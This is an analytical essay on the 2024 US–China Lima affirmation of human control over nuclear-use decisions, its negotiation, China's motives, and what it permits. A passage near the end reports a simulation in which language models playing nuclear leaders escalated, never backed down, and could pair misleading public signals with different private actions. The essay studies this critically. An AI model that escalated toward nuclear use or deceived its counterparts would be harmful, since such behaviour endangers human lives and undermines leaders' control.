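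Sullivan also met Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. No American official had met a vice-chairman of the commission in eight years. The meeting with Zhang gave the White House an unusually good opportunity to raise human control with someone who would have a part in China's nuclear decisions. When a reporter asked about the meeting, Sullivan mentioned Taiwan, the South China Sea and cyber issues, but it is unknown whether nuclear command came up.

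### The last two months

The conference series that had begun in The Hague met in Seoul in September 2024. Its organisers presented a Blueprint for Action on military AI, which included a reference to nuclear weapons, according to *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). China did not sign the blueprint, and a reporter had this refusal in mind when asking Sullivan in Lima whether Beijing's position had changed.

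There is too little evidence to conclude that China changed its mind in the weeks between Seoul and Lima. Signing a document that dozens of governments had drafted is a different decision from agreeing on one sentence with the United States, and China could have been negotiating the sentence while refusing to sign the document. Sullivan did not dispute another reporter's assumption that the two sides had settled the wording before the presidents met, but it is not known when they did so.

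Sullivan has given two slightly different accounts of how long the negotiation took. In January 2026 he wrote that it had taken "more than a year of negotiation", but the following month he told PBS "nearly a year". The Lima meeting was a year and a day after Woodside, so the longer figure would mean that talks on the statement began before Woodside, and the shorter one that they began afterwards. He was probably rounding both times. The reports of an American attempt at Woodside support the longer figure. If the count starts with his June 2023 speech, Washington had been pursuing the idea for more than 17 months.

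MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that there was much to negotiate. They think each government already intended to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two sides bargained over "the timing and context of the announcement". They cite no participant for this. Their guess is reasonable for the American side, whose policy had been public since 2022, and it would help explain why such a short sentence took a year. But the matching readouts suggest that officials worked on the wording too.

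It is also unclear who those officials were. In an article written before a Trump–Xi summit planned for September 2026, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel mentions in passing that the two governments launched a working group in 2024 on "nuclear command and control issues". He gives no exact date, members or agenda. Biden's aides had said after Woodside that there would be no formal discussions of the subject, and Sullivan did not mention such a group when he listed the results of his Beijing visit or in his later accounts. Kimmel may know of a group that neither government announced, or he may be using "working group" loosely for the handful of officials who must have exchanged drafts. Until someone else confirms that the group existed, it is safer to assume that the sentence came from the talks between Sullivan and Wang and the work of their staffs.

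No Chinese official appears to have publicly described the negotiation. The Chinese participants in the Brookings event discussed their own unofficial dialogue. Sullivan is the source for what is known of Xi's and Wang's attitudes, and he told the Times that both men had accepted in principle that AI required some cooperation. Neither government has released a draft. It is therefore impossible to say whether China's armed forces approved the wording or whether Beijing asked for anything in return.

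The most important unanswered question is why the Lima sentence is narrower than the clause of February 2023. China may have insisted on the cut, or the Americans may never have offered Beijing the longer version. When Sullivan, Dean and Chhabra described the goal in public in 2023 and 2024, they all spoke of who decides on or authorises nuclear use. In reports of their remarks, none of them asks China to keep humans in charge of the warning data and advice that a leader receives beforehand.

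## Why did China hesitate, and why did it then agree?

No Chinese official appears to have explained publicly why Beijing held back for more than a year, or why it then affirmed human control in Lima. American officials, Western analysts and Chinese scholars have suggested reasons, mostly inferred from China's actions. Those actions are fairly good evidence, because China several times had to endorse a specific text, oppose it or abstain. The most informative case came in Seoul, two months before Lima.

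### The Seoul text

The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Paragraph 5 of its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), says it is "especially crucial" that people stay involved in, and in control of, every step critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The paragraph brought back the American formula of 2022, which the State Department had dropped from its own declaration, and added that requiring human control did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

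More than 90 states sent representatives to the summit and 61 supported its document, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document, a long text on military AI with half a paragraph on nuclear decisions. The headline of an AFP report published by Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), misleadingly suggests that China had rejected a nuclear agreement.

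China may have objected to other parts of the Blueprint, such as paragraph 19, which acknowledges the American political declaration that Beijing had refused to join. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, 30 countries at the summit, including China, did not endorse the Blueprint. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain and France endorsed it, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. At most five of the 30 could therefore have been protecting nuclear plans of their own.

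Still, DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* notes that China had endorsed a modest "call to action" at the first summit in The Hague in 2023, so it did not object to the conference series itself. It objected to something in the longer 2024 text, plausibly the nuclear clause, or to the politics around it.

Chinese officials did not clear this up. Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. He urged all countries, "especially the major powers", to be prudent and responsible with military AI, respect each other's security concerns and avoid miscalculation, according to *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. The next day, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered a Chinese broadcaster's question about the summit. In the ministry's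 transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), she lists China's principles for governing AI and calls for consensus through dialogue. She did not say why China stayed out, and she did not mention nuclear weapons.

China may never have objected to the principle of human control. *China's nuclear noncommitment* (GZERO Media, 2024) cites experts who said Beijing had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided a direct official statement. If they were right, the question is why China would not officially state a principle it already seemed to accept.

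### Distrust of the offer

Sullivan wrote in 2026 that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical of US risk-reduction proposals". This is a generalisation by an American official who had an interest in showing that the agreement was hard to get. But Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described a similar reluctance in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024). He reported that Chinese officials were saying ever more clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. Sullivan argues nearly the opposite, that intense competition makes talks on risk necessary. If each government believed its own argument, Washington would have pressed hardest for talks when competition was most intense, which is also when Beijing would have been least willing to hold them.

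Chinese specialists also had a more specific reason for suspicion. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a review of their writing, reports a broad worry that AI would help an enemy find and destroy China's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. A 2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper described drone swarms that could penetrate air defences and strike first. Others doubted this, because drones carry too little explosive to destroy hardened silos. A pledge of human control does not reduce the danger of such a first strike, because an American president could keep the pledge and still order an attack that AI had made possible.

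Beijing also wanted to talk about chips. Its readout of the Geneva talks, quoted by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions in AI. In July 2024, the researchers Mathew Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong suggested in *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, published in The Diplomat, that Beijing might be holding out for concessions. If so, it got no visible concessions on chips. Xi still criticised the controls in his opening remarks in Lima, and Sullivan said Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep them.

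After Woodside, Lawfare suggested that China's hesitation might reflect reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary makes it. A Chinese official who suspected no trick and thought human control was a good idea could still mark the proposal down because it came from Washington. Lawfare added that the United States would have conceded nothing new, since it had already made the commitment on its own, and Yeo and Jeong made the same point. That is a separate argument about bargaining, because even an unbiased Chinese negotiator would have seen little reason to offer anything in return for a promise the Americans had already made.

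A later UN vote partly tests whether China hesitated because the proposal came from the United States. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Its text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems. The United States voted against it, so Beijing could not have discounted it as an American offer. China still abstained, according to an RSIS commentary on the vote. Reactive devaluation may still have played some part in 2023, but China's caution evidently did not depend on the proposal being American.

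It also fits poorly with the outcome, since the Lima sentence was still an American proposal, though joint drafting might have made this matter less. The White House readout's "prudent and responsible" wording on military AI resembles the attitude Ma and Mao both urged in September. The same paragraph also promotes AI "for good", another of the principles Mao listed. These are stock phrases, so the overlap is weak evidence, but it suggests that Chinese officials helped write the rest of the paragraph containing the nuclear sentence.

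### The Russian factor

Sullivan is the main source for the claim that Russia held China back. He wrote that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and that talks between Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear security "would open daylight between Russia and China". He did not say which bodies or which language.

The public votes were on related subjects, but they show how closely China followed Russia. In 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia voted against and China abstained, Breaking Defense reported. Zhao told the same outlet that China seemed hesitant to give the Assembly a larger role in regulating military AI. It preferred talks in Geneva that work by consensus, where any state can block a text. Some of China's caution at the UN was therefore unrelated to Russia.

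China and Russia had moved further apart on military AI by November 2024. On 6 November, ten days before Biden and Xi met in Lima, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on a resolution about military AI in general. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records 165 votes in favour, with only Russia and North Korea against. China was not among the six abstainers. When the full Assembly voted on 24 December, China voted yes and Russia no, according to the roll-call for the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The Netherlands and South Korea, which introduced the resolution, had also hosted the two REAIM summits, so China was supporting a text from the governments whose Blueprint it had just declined.

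On this evidence, loyalty to Moscow can't have been a firm barrier by late 2024. It might have mattered more a year earlier, and it might matter more for nuclear weapons than for military AI generally, since Russia is one of the two largest nuclear powers and Paul Dean had asked it for the same statement in May. But Russia's position did not soften before Lima, so if China stopped waiting for Russia, it was because of a change on China's side. On 6 November Russia also voted against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, whose goal the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls "unacceptable".

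Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks China moved towards the agreement because Vladimir Putin's talk of using tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine had rattled its leadership. He points out that China made sure its joint communiqué with Russia in May 2024 repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Xi may well have been alarmed, but by Sheridan's own account Putin's threats had worried him since 2022, and China still held back in Geneva and Seoul two years later. Alarm at Russia could have made China more receptive in general, but it would not explain why China agreed in November 2024.

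### The arsenal and no first use

China was expanding its nuclear forces quickly while the United States was asking for this commitment. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile. This gave China reason to avoid any talks that might lead to counting warheads. But AI can be discussed separately from the arsenal. Before a Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) predicted that the two leaders would avoid the arsenal but said they could make progress on AI.

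The one-sentence statement that Dean requested would have revealed nothing about warheads or missiles, so China's reluctance to discuss its arsenal better explains why it broke off arms control consultations than why it withheld the statement. Beijing might have feared that the statement would lead to requests for inspections or for details of its command system, rather than fearing the statement itself.

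Another explanation is that Chinese strategists think the Americans are asking for the wrong promise. China has pledged no first use since its first nuclear test in 1964, and Zhao (2021), in *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, describes China as the only nuclear-armed country whose pledge is unconditional. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese major general, called the policy a "cornerstone of China's nuclear strategy". A contributor to The Japan Times (2024), who quoted him, had heard about the pledge in every conversation with Chinese counterparts for at least 20 years. On this view, requiring human control does not address the larger danger, which is that a human in Washington could decide to use nuclear weapons first.

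China's behaviour in early 2024 fits this reading. In February it proposed a treaty on no first use, while Washington was seeking the statement on human control. But no Chinese official appears to have made one a condition of the other, and the United States had not accepted no first use by November. If China ever set such a condition, it dropped it without getting anything on no first use in return.

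### Room for the technology

Chinese military writers see uses for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The European Leadership Network published a survey of this literature in 2023. The Jamestown Foundation describes a 2021 article in China's *Journal of Intelligence* that predicts AI will screen early-warning data, tell real alarms from false ones and suggest responses to commanders. According to the US Department of Defense, China is building the sensors that would supply data to such software.

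Other Chinese specialists see dangers. One writer argued that AI models would be unreliable in the nuclear field because there is so little data to train them on. Analysts have also warned of deepfakes of senior leaders and of enemies feeding the models misleading data. Jamestown cautions that Beijing has been opaque about its plans, so this debate shows only what Chinese specialists think is possible. None of the uses discussed would have a machine give the launch order.

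A wish to keep these options open would explain both China's hesitation and its later agreement. A government planning to use AI in early warning would hesitate over a promise that covers all actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, since early warning is one of them. But it would lose nothing by promising that a person will make the decision itself. China has handled autonomous weapons in much the same way. According to Breaking Defense, Beijing says it supports a ban on them but defines them as systems that nobody can oversee or shut off, which excludes almost everything a military would want to build.

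| Text | What it says about nuclear weapons | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | humans control actions critical to informing and executing decisions | did not endorse | not invited | endorsed |
| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | humans control the decision | affirmed | not involved | affirmed |
| UN resolution on AI in NC3, December 2025 | humans control and oversee NC3 systems | abstained | against | against |

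China accepted the narrow text but did not endorse the two wider ones. Three cases are too few to prove much, particularly as both the forum and the wording changed each time. China also abstained on the 2025 resolution, a milder response than that of the nuclear powers that had signed the 2022 working paper, all of which voted against it. Other governments evidently had problems with the wider texts too.

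### What changed by November

The best-documented explanation for China's change of position is that the Lima text was shorter than the Seoul text, since the two can be compared directly. Yeo and Jeong had proposed something similar that July. They thought a formal pact on the whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system "highly implausible" and suggested splitting the system into stages. For example, the United States might promise full human control of targeting, while China promised human involvement in the final decision. In Lima, both countries made roughly the promise that Yeo and Jeong had suggested for China. There is no sign that the negotiators got the idea from them.

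If the text became shorter, the concession was at least partly American, but nobody outside the two governments knows when that happened. Sullivan had publicly described a narrow goal in June 2023, and if the White House offered Beijing the short sentence from the start, its length can't explain the delay.

Xi may also have wanted to end his dealings with Biden on good terms, since Lima was their last meeting during Biden's presidency and came 11 days after Donald Trump won the election. But a favour would have made more sense at Woodside, when Biden had more than a year left in office and was seeking re-election. Relations were also not especially warm. Sheridan mentions that China had just snubbed the American defence secretary over Taiwan.

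China may also have agreed to the sentence to signal to Trump that it would be a reasonable partner. Xi said in Lima that China was "ready to work with the new U.S. administration", according to the American station The Public's Radio (2024). But Beijing did little to draw attention to the sentence. Xinhua's English headline, for example, was about AI cooperation. And if officials settled the wording before the election on 5 November, they could not have known that Trump would win, though they might have wanted to send a signal to whoever did.

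A third explanation for the timing is that Beijing may have feared the requests that could follow a statement. Biden's officials had two months left in office and could not press China for follow-up talks about its command system, so this would have been the safest time to make the statement. The short time left would also have made a narrow text easier for the Americans to accept.

China's wish for credit as a responsible AI power would explain why the sentence appears in a paragraph about AI cooperation and the two countries' UN resolutions. Xi had launched a Global Initiative for AI Governance in October 2023, and coverage of the Seoul summit had damaged the image the initiative was meant to build. The Global Times complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to back the Blueprint. The vote of 6 November and the Lima sentence followed within ten weeks of the summit. However,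 Xi already had this motive at Woodside, a month after he launched the initiative, and it did not produce a statement there. The credit also may not have gone to him, since GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called the agreement "a big victory" for Biden.

The simplest suggestion is that Beijing agreed because it judged that it would lose nothing by accepting the sentence. That may be right, but it would have lost about as little in 2023, so the timing must have another explanation. Either the earlier American proposals asked for more, or something about November 2024 made the gesture worthwhile.

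The most likely account combines several of these explanations. Beijing probably accepted the principle all along but disliked the American formula and the talks that might follow from it. It agreed once it had a sentence that covered only the final decision and a last meeting with Biden at which to issue it. The timing clearly favours motives tied to the end of Biden's term, but it doesn't show whether Beijing wanted to extend a courtesy to Biden, send a signal to Trump or avoid follow-up. Dated drafts would help distinguish some of these explanations. If the short wording was already on offer at Woodside, Beijing changed its position because of the timing. If the wording first appeared in the autumn of 2024, the Americans had changed what they were asking Beijing to accept.

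## What does the sentence permit and forbid?

The Lima affirmation, the sentence China accepted, covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Of six ways a military might use AI, it clearly rules out only one, a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The longer American formula of 2022 puts conditions on three more by keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Neither text prevents a leader from approving whatever a machine recommends or covers a machine's cyberattack on the other side's command system.

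This section uses "forbid" loosely. The sentence forbids an action if a government could not take it and still maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone could hold the government to that.

### A system that launches when the leaders are dead

The Lima affirmation rules out a system that automatically fires a country's missiles when sensors detect nuclear explosions and the system has lost contact with the leadership, because no human decides whether to launch. Soviet authorities reportedly rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter that would have worked roughly this way.

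Once the system was on, its sensors would determine whether the conditions for retaliation had been met, and if the sensors were wrong, nobody could stop the launch. A government might still argue that a human decided, because the leader who switched the system on gave a conditional order to retaliate. But if switching a machine on counts as controlling its later decisions, the sentence doesn't exclude any machine.

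The American formula also excludes the system. It assumes that the president makes a decision and others carry it out, but with this system there is no such decision and no human in the loop.

Few people expect a government to build a fully autonomous nuclear weapons system, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, an essay published by New Paradigms Forum, calls "not terribly likely". But a government could have a strategic motive to build one. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. Facing such a system, an enemy can no longer hope that a leader will hesitate or die before giving the order. So the exclusion has some meaning, even if neither country currently wants such a system.

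### AI that declares an attack or ranks the options

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is under way, and the leader then decides what to do. As worded, the Lima affirmation permits this, since a human makes the decision.

Anyone claiming a violation has to argue that a leader who depends on a machine for the facts doesn't really control the decision. This argument has some force. If a leader has already resolved to retaliate against any nuclear attack, the only open question is whether an attack is happening, and the machine's report settles it. The argument is strongest under launch on warning, where no explosion has yet confirmed the report. But neither government included anything like it in its readout, and a government that installed such software could point to the sentence's wording.

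The American formula gives a clearer answer. A report of an attack is critical to informing the president's decision, so a human must be in the loop. Sending an alert straight from the software to the president would break the commitment. The system would comply if an analyst had to confirm the alert first, even if that took only five seconds.

AI that ranks strike options is easier to defend under the Lima text, because the leader still chooses among them. The American formula is harder to apply here than to attack warning, because the answer depends heavily on the undefined word "critical". The Department of Defense could say that a ranking is a convenience as long as the president sees every option. That defence would fail if the software dropped the options it ranked lowest, or if the president had time to read only the top one. The more natural reading would require a planner to check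 the ranking before it reached the president.

### AI that changes the targets after the order

The hardest of the six questions is whether the Lima affirmation allows software to redirect a warhead if a president orders a strike on a group of mobile missile launchers and one of them drives away while the missiles are in the air. The answer depends on what "the decision to use nuclear weapons" includes.

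If the decision is only a yes or no, everything after the president makes it is execution, which the sentence doesn't mention. But presidents choose an option with particular targets. An AI system that follows the same launcher a few kilometres down a road seems to be carrying out the president's order. If it instead picks a different launcher, parked beside a city, that looks more like a new decision that no human has made. The sentence arguably forbids such a switch, but a government could reasonably disagree.

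American officials have faced a similar problem with conventional weapons. In a 2023 report, a State Department advisory board urged the United States to resist the phrase "human control" (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, SIPRI). The board thought the phrase implied supervising a weapon until impact, which militaries usually don't do with precision-guided munitions. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

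The United States nevertheless uses "human control" for nuclear weapons. It could accept the phrase in Lima without the problem that worried the board, because there the phrase applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons and not to a weapon in flight. This favours the narrow reading, at least as an account of what the Americans thought they were affirming.

Under the 2022 formula, "executing" covers the period after the order. A human would have to approve a new target, since choosing one is surely critical, but would not have to approve an ordinary course correction.

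### Three minutes to approve

In the most troubling case, a leader learns that missiles are on the way, has three minutes left to decide, and approves the option a machine recommends.

The plain text of the Lima affirmation permits a human to approve a machine's proposal to use nuclear weapons, however hastily, because the human still makes the decision and could refuse. The American formula also permits this, because approving the proposal is enough to count as being "in the loop".

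The word "control" gives a critic a slightly stronger argument. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias: The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to "meaningfully control" an AI system. In this usage, control comes in degrees, and a leader who cannot check a recommendation has little of it. However, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally agree on human control over nuclear decisions but have no consensus on how to define it or put it into practice.

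There is also a good argument against the stricter reading. Leaders had only minutes to respond to a missile attack long before AI. If hurried approval breaches the sentence, a president who approves a general's recommendation in three minutes comes close to breaching it too. Yet the word "maintain" implies that those older arrangements count as human control. A defender of the stricter reading can answer that a president can question a general and judge whether he sounds sure. That difference is real but one of degree, and the text sets no threshold.

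### A machine that attacks the other side's command system

The Lima affirmation doesn't cover an AI agent breaking into China's or America's nuclear command system (NC3) without a human order, because a break-in is not a use of a nuclear weapon. The American formula doesn't either, since it concerns only the president's own decisions.

An intrusion into a nuclear command network could still start a nuclear war. The government that finds it may conclude that the other side is preparing a first strike, and may have only minutes to work out whether anyone ordered it. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes separate proposals by an American and a Chinese scholar to keep such intrusions under human authority. Both scholars presented this as a rule that the two governments still need to adopt.

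One could read the Lima sentence broadly enough to cover this case. It affirms the need for human control without specifying whose, and an attack that cut Xi off from his missile forces would reduce human control over a nuclear decision. The American formula can't be read that broadly, because it refers to "the President". But read this way, the Lima sentence would also forbid a cyberattack that a human had ordered, since that would cut Xi off just as well. It is very unlikely that either government meant to promise not to interfere with the other's command system.

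| Use of AI | Lima affirmation, plain text | US formula of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Launches by itself if the leaders are dead | excludes it | excludes it |
| Declares that an attack is under way | permits it | requires a person to confirm the warning |
| Ranks strike options for a leader | permits it | probably requires a person to check the ranking |
| Retargets missiles after the order | unclear for a new target | requires a person to approve a new target |
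| Makes a recommendation that a leader approves in three minutes | permits it | permits it |
| Attacks the other side's NC3 by cyber means | does not cover it | does not cover it |

### What the two nuclear forces use now

No public evidence clearly shows either country's nuclear forces using AI in any of these six ways, but the evidence is thin, and much of it consists of plans and guesses.

The best American evidence comes from the commanders of US Strategic Command. In October 2024 General Cotton called AI a "force multiplier" but said "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", as Saalman records. In written testimony the following March, he said the command still had a "gap" to bridge before it could adopt AI in its nuclear systems architecture, and he asked for more data scientists.

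A year later Cotton's successor went further. In a speech for the Arms Control Association, Kimball quotes the new commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it to analyse "vast data streams". This doesn't establish that the gap Cotton described has closed, because the command's mission includes a good deal of planning and intelligence work outside the nuclear command network. The data streams may include missile warnings. If they do, the Lima affirmation permits this use, but the American formula allows it only with a human in the loop.

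Saalman found other American uses of AI, mostly well away from a launch decision. The agency that maintains the warheads plans to use AI in design, manufacturing and inspection. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. The B-52 bomber force appears to use AI in maintenance and mission planning. A possible use closer to the president is in the conference-call system for national leaders, which an Air Force centre lists among the systems it could integrate AI into. Saalman found no sign that AI retargets missiles in flight. The Trident missile corrects its course by the stars, but she found no explicit mention of AI in it, and the Minuteman III doesn't learn or adapt as an AI system would.

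She makes stronger claims about China in her summary than in her detailed chapter. In the summary, she writes that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance, decision-making and situational awareness into a list of missiles, radars and bombers. In the chapter, she writes, for instance, that two bombers "may have some level" of AI and that missiles with hypersonic gliders are prime candidates for it. The chapter is more reliable, since she worked from open technical, media and industry reports that often don't explain what the AI does.

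Some of the Chinese projects concern attack warning. A state missile company began work in 2015 on software that uses deep learning to recognise targets and combines data from several radars. The air force's early-warning academy has reportedly worked on AI to predict the path of hypersonic weapons. The project nearest to retargeting involves the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Saalman thinks AI pattern recognition would help it hit moving ships. That is a conventional mission, but any software that let the missile choose among ships would remain if it were fitted with a nuclear warhead.

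Saalman concludes that because the two countries are not equally open about NC3, it is difficult to tell at which stages of a nuclear decision human control would apply. An outsider can't check whether China complies with even the narrow reading of the Lima sentence.

### Does the person who decides still control the outcome?

A leader who formally makes the decision might follow a machine's advice almost every time or ignore it. No experiment has tested how presidents would treat such advice when facing a nuclear attack, but researchers have tested how people treat it in simpler military tasks.

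The largest of these studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States and China. Participants looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random. Some participants learned that their adviser had gone through extensive testing, others that testing was still under way.

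People changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. They did so about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. The people who deferred most had just enough knowledge to feel confident in the technology, and a national leader could easily be one of them.

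Switching isn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right, so a later study measured switches to a wrong answer separately. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the modelled rates were about 8% and 18%.

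They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms far more often than they over-trust them. The 45% figure is probably too high. Each cadet did five easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 520 trials with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected the advice. The researchers do acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

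Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces an abstract describing two experiments in which 2,015 military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The researchers found strong aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and less aversion when the advice came with an explanation. A nuclear strike would cause more collateral damage than any other kind, so a leader might well be more inclined to reject an AI's advice than the aircraft studies suggest.

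Together, these studies count against the idea that people simply obey machines. But their subjects could mostly judge the matter for themselves. The cadets could look at the aircraft's wing and tail, and the researchers left out the rounds in which a key feature was completely hidden because nobody could check the advice. A leader with three minutes to decide is in a position similar to those omitted rounds, unable to see the missiles and dependent on sensors and staff. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people more often make the error of trusting a system when it is wrong if it is consistently very accurate. A warning system good enough for nuclear use would have to be very accurate. Kahn and colleagues add that a military could create the same problem through written procedures that told staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warranted.

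On the separate question of what a machine would recommend, Payne ran 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns, in which commercial language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell.

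No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, repeats the widely reported figure that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" 95% of the time. Payne writes that strategic nuclear attack was rare, so the 95% must include much smaller uses of nuclear weapons.

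His finding about deadlines may matter more for a leader in a hurry. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude won all of its open-ended games but a third of those with a limit. One model that seemed passive without a deadline became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out and it faced defeat. A model advising a leader during a missile attack would always have a deadline, and officers who had tested it in calmer exercises might not know how it would behave.

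The simulation has limits. The models played leaders and had no human to persuade, so they might act differently as advisers. They were general-purpose products, and newer ones have since replaced them. The experiment had only 21 games and no human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study that made this comparison, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it. No one appears to have tested the case that matters most here, in which a person under severe time pressure receives advice from such a model about something the person can't verify.

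### Could AI give leaders more control?

People also make mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading. A leader who acts on a false belief formally controls the decision but may bring about the opposite of what he wants. If AI makes his beliefs more accurate, it strengthens human control in the sense most people care about.

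Some Chinese specialists make this case for nuclear weapons. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that, where nuclear-armed countries don't trust each other and can't guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Neither use requires a machine to decide anything. The Lima affirmation allows both. The American formula also allows them if a person checks the result, so its wider coverage wouldn't deprive a leader of better warning.

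The claim that AI gives leaders more time is more doubtful. In conventional war, militaries seem to have used the time they saved to act faster. Kahn and colleagues report that one US Army corps, using the Maven targeting system, needed 20 people to match a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used the system to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days, and their forces struck thousands of targets in a short period.

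Nuclear warning differs from a bombing campaign in a way that favours the optimists. In a bombing campaign, the attacker sets the pace, so faster analysis naturally leads to more strikes. When missiles are already in flight, their arrival sets the deadline, so faster analysis could give the leader more time to decide. Whether it does depends on procedure. A president could order that the saved time go to deliberation and have staff rehearse this, but neither the Lima sentence nor the 2022 formula requires it.

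The gain for one side can also be a loss for the other. The Tsinghua authors who welcomed better reconnaissance shared the common Chinese worry about a first strike guided by AI, in their case against mobile missile launchers. Leaders in Beijing who feared losing those missiles would feel pressure to fire before they were sure what was happening. American AI would then have shortened the time for a Chinese decision without touching China's command system. This would not breach the Lima affirmation, because a human in Beijing would still make the decision.

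## Does it bind either country's nuclear doctrine?

The Lima affirmation is a political commitment and creates no obligation under international law. Either country could still write it into its own laws or its nuclear doctrine, the official principles on when and how it would use nuclear weapons, but neither appears to have done so. The most specific American rule on human control over nuclear use predates Lima and has probably lapsed since.

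### Why the sentence is not a treaty

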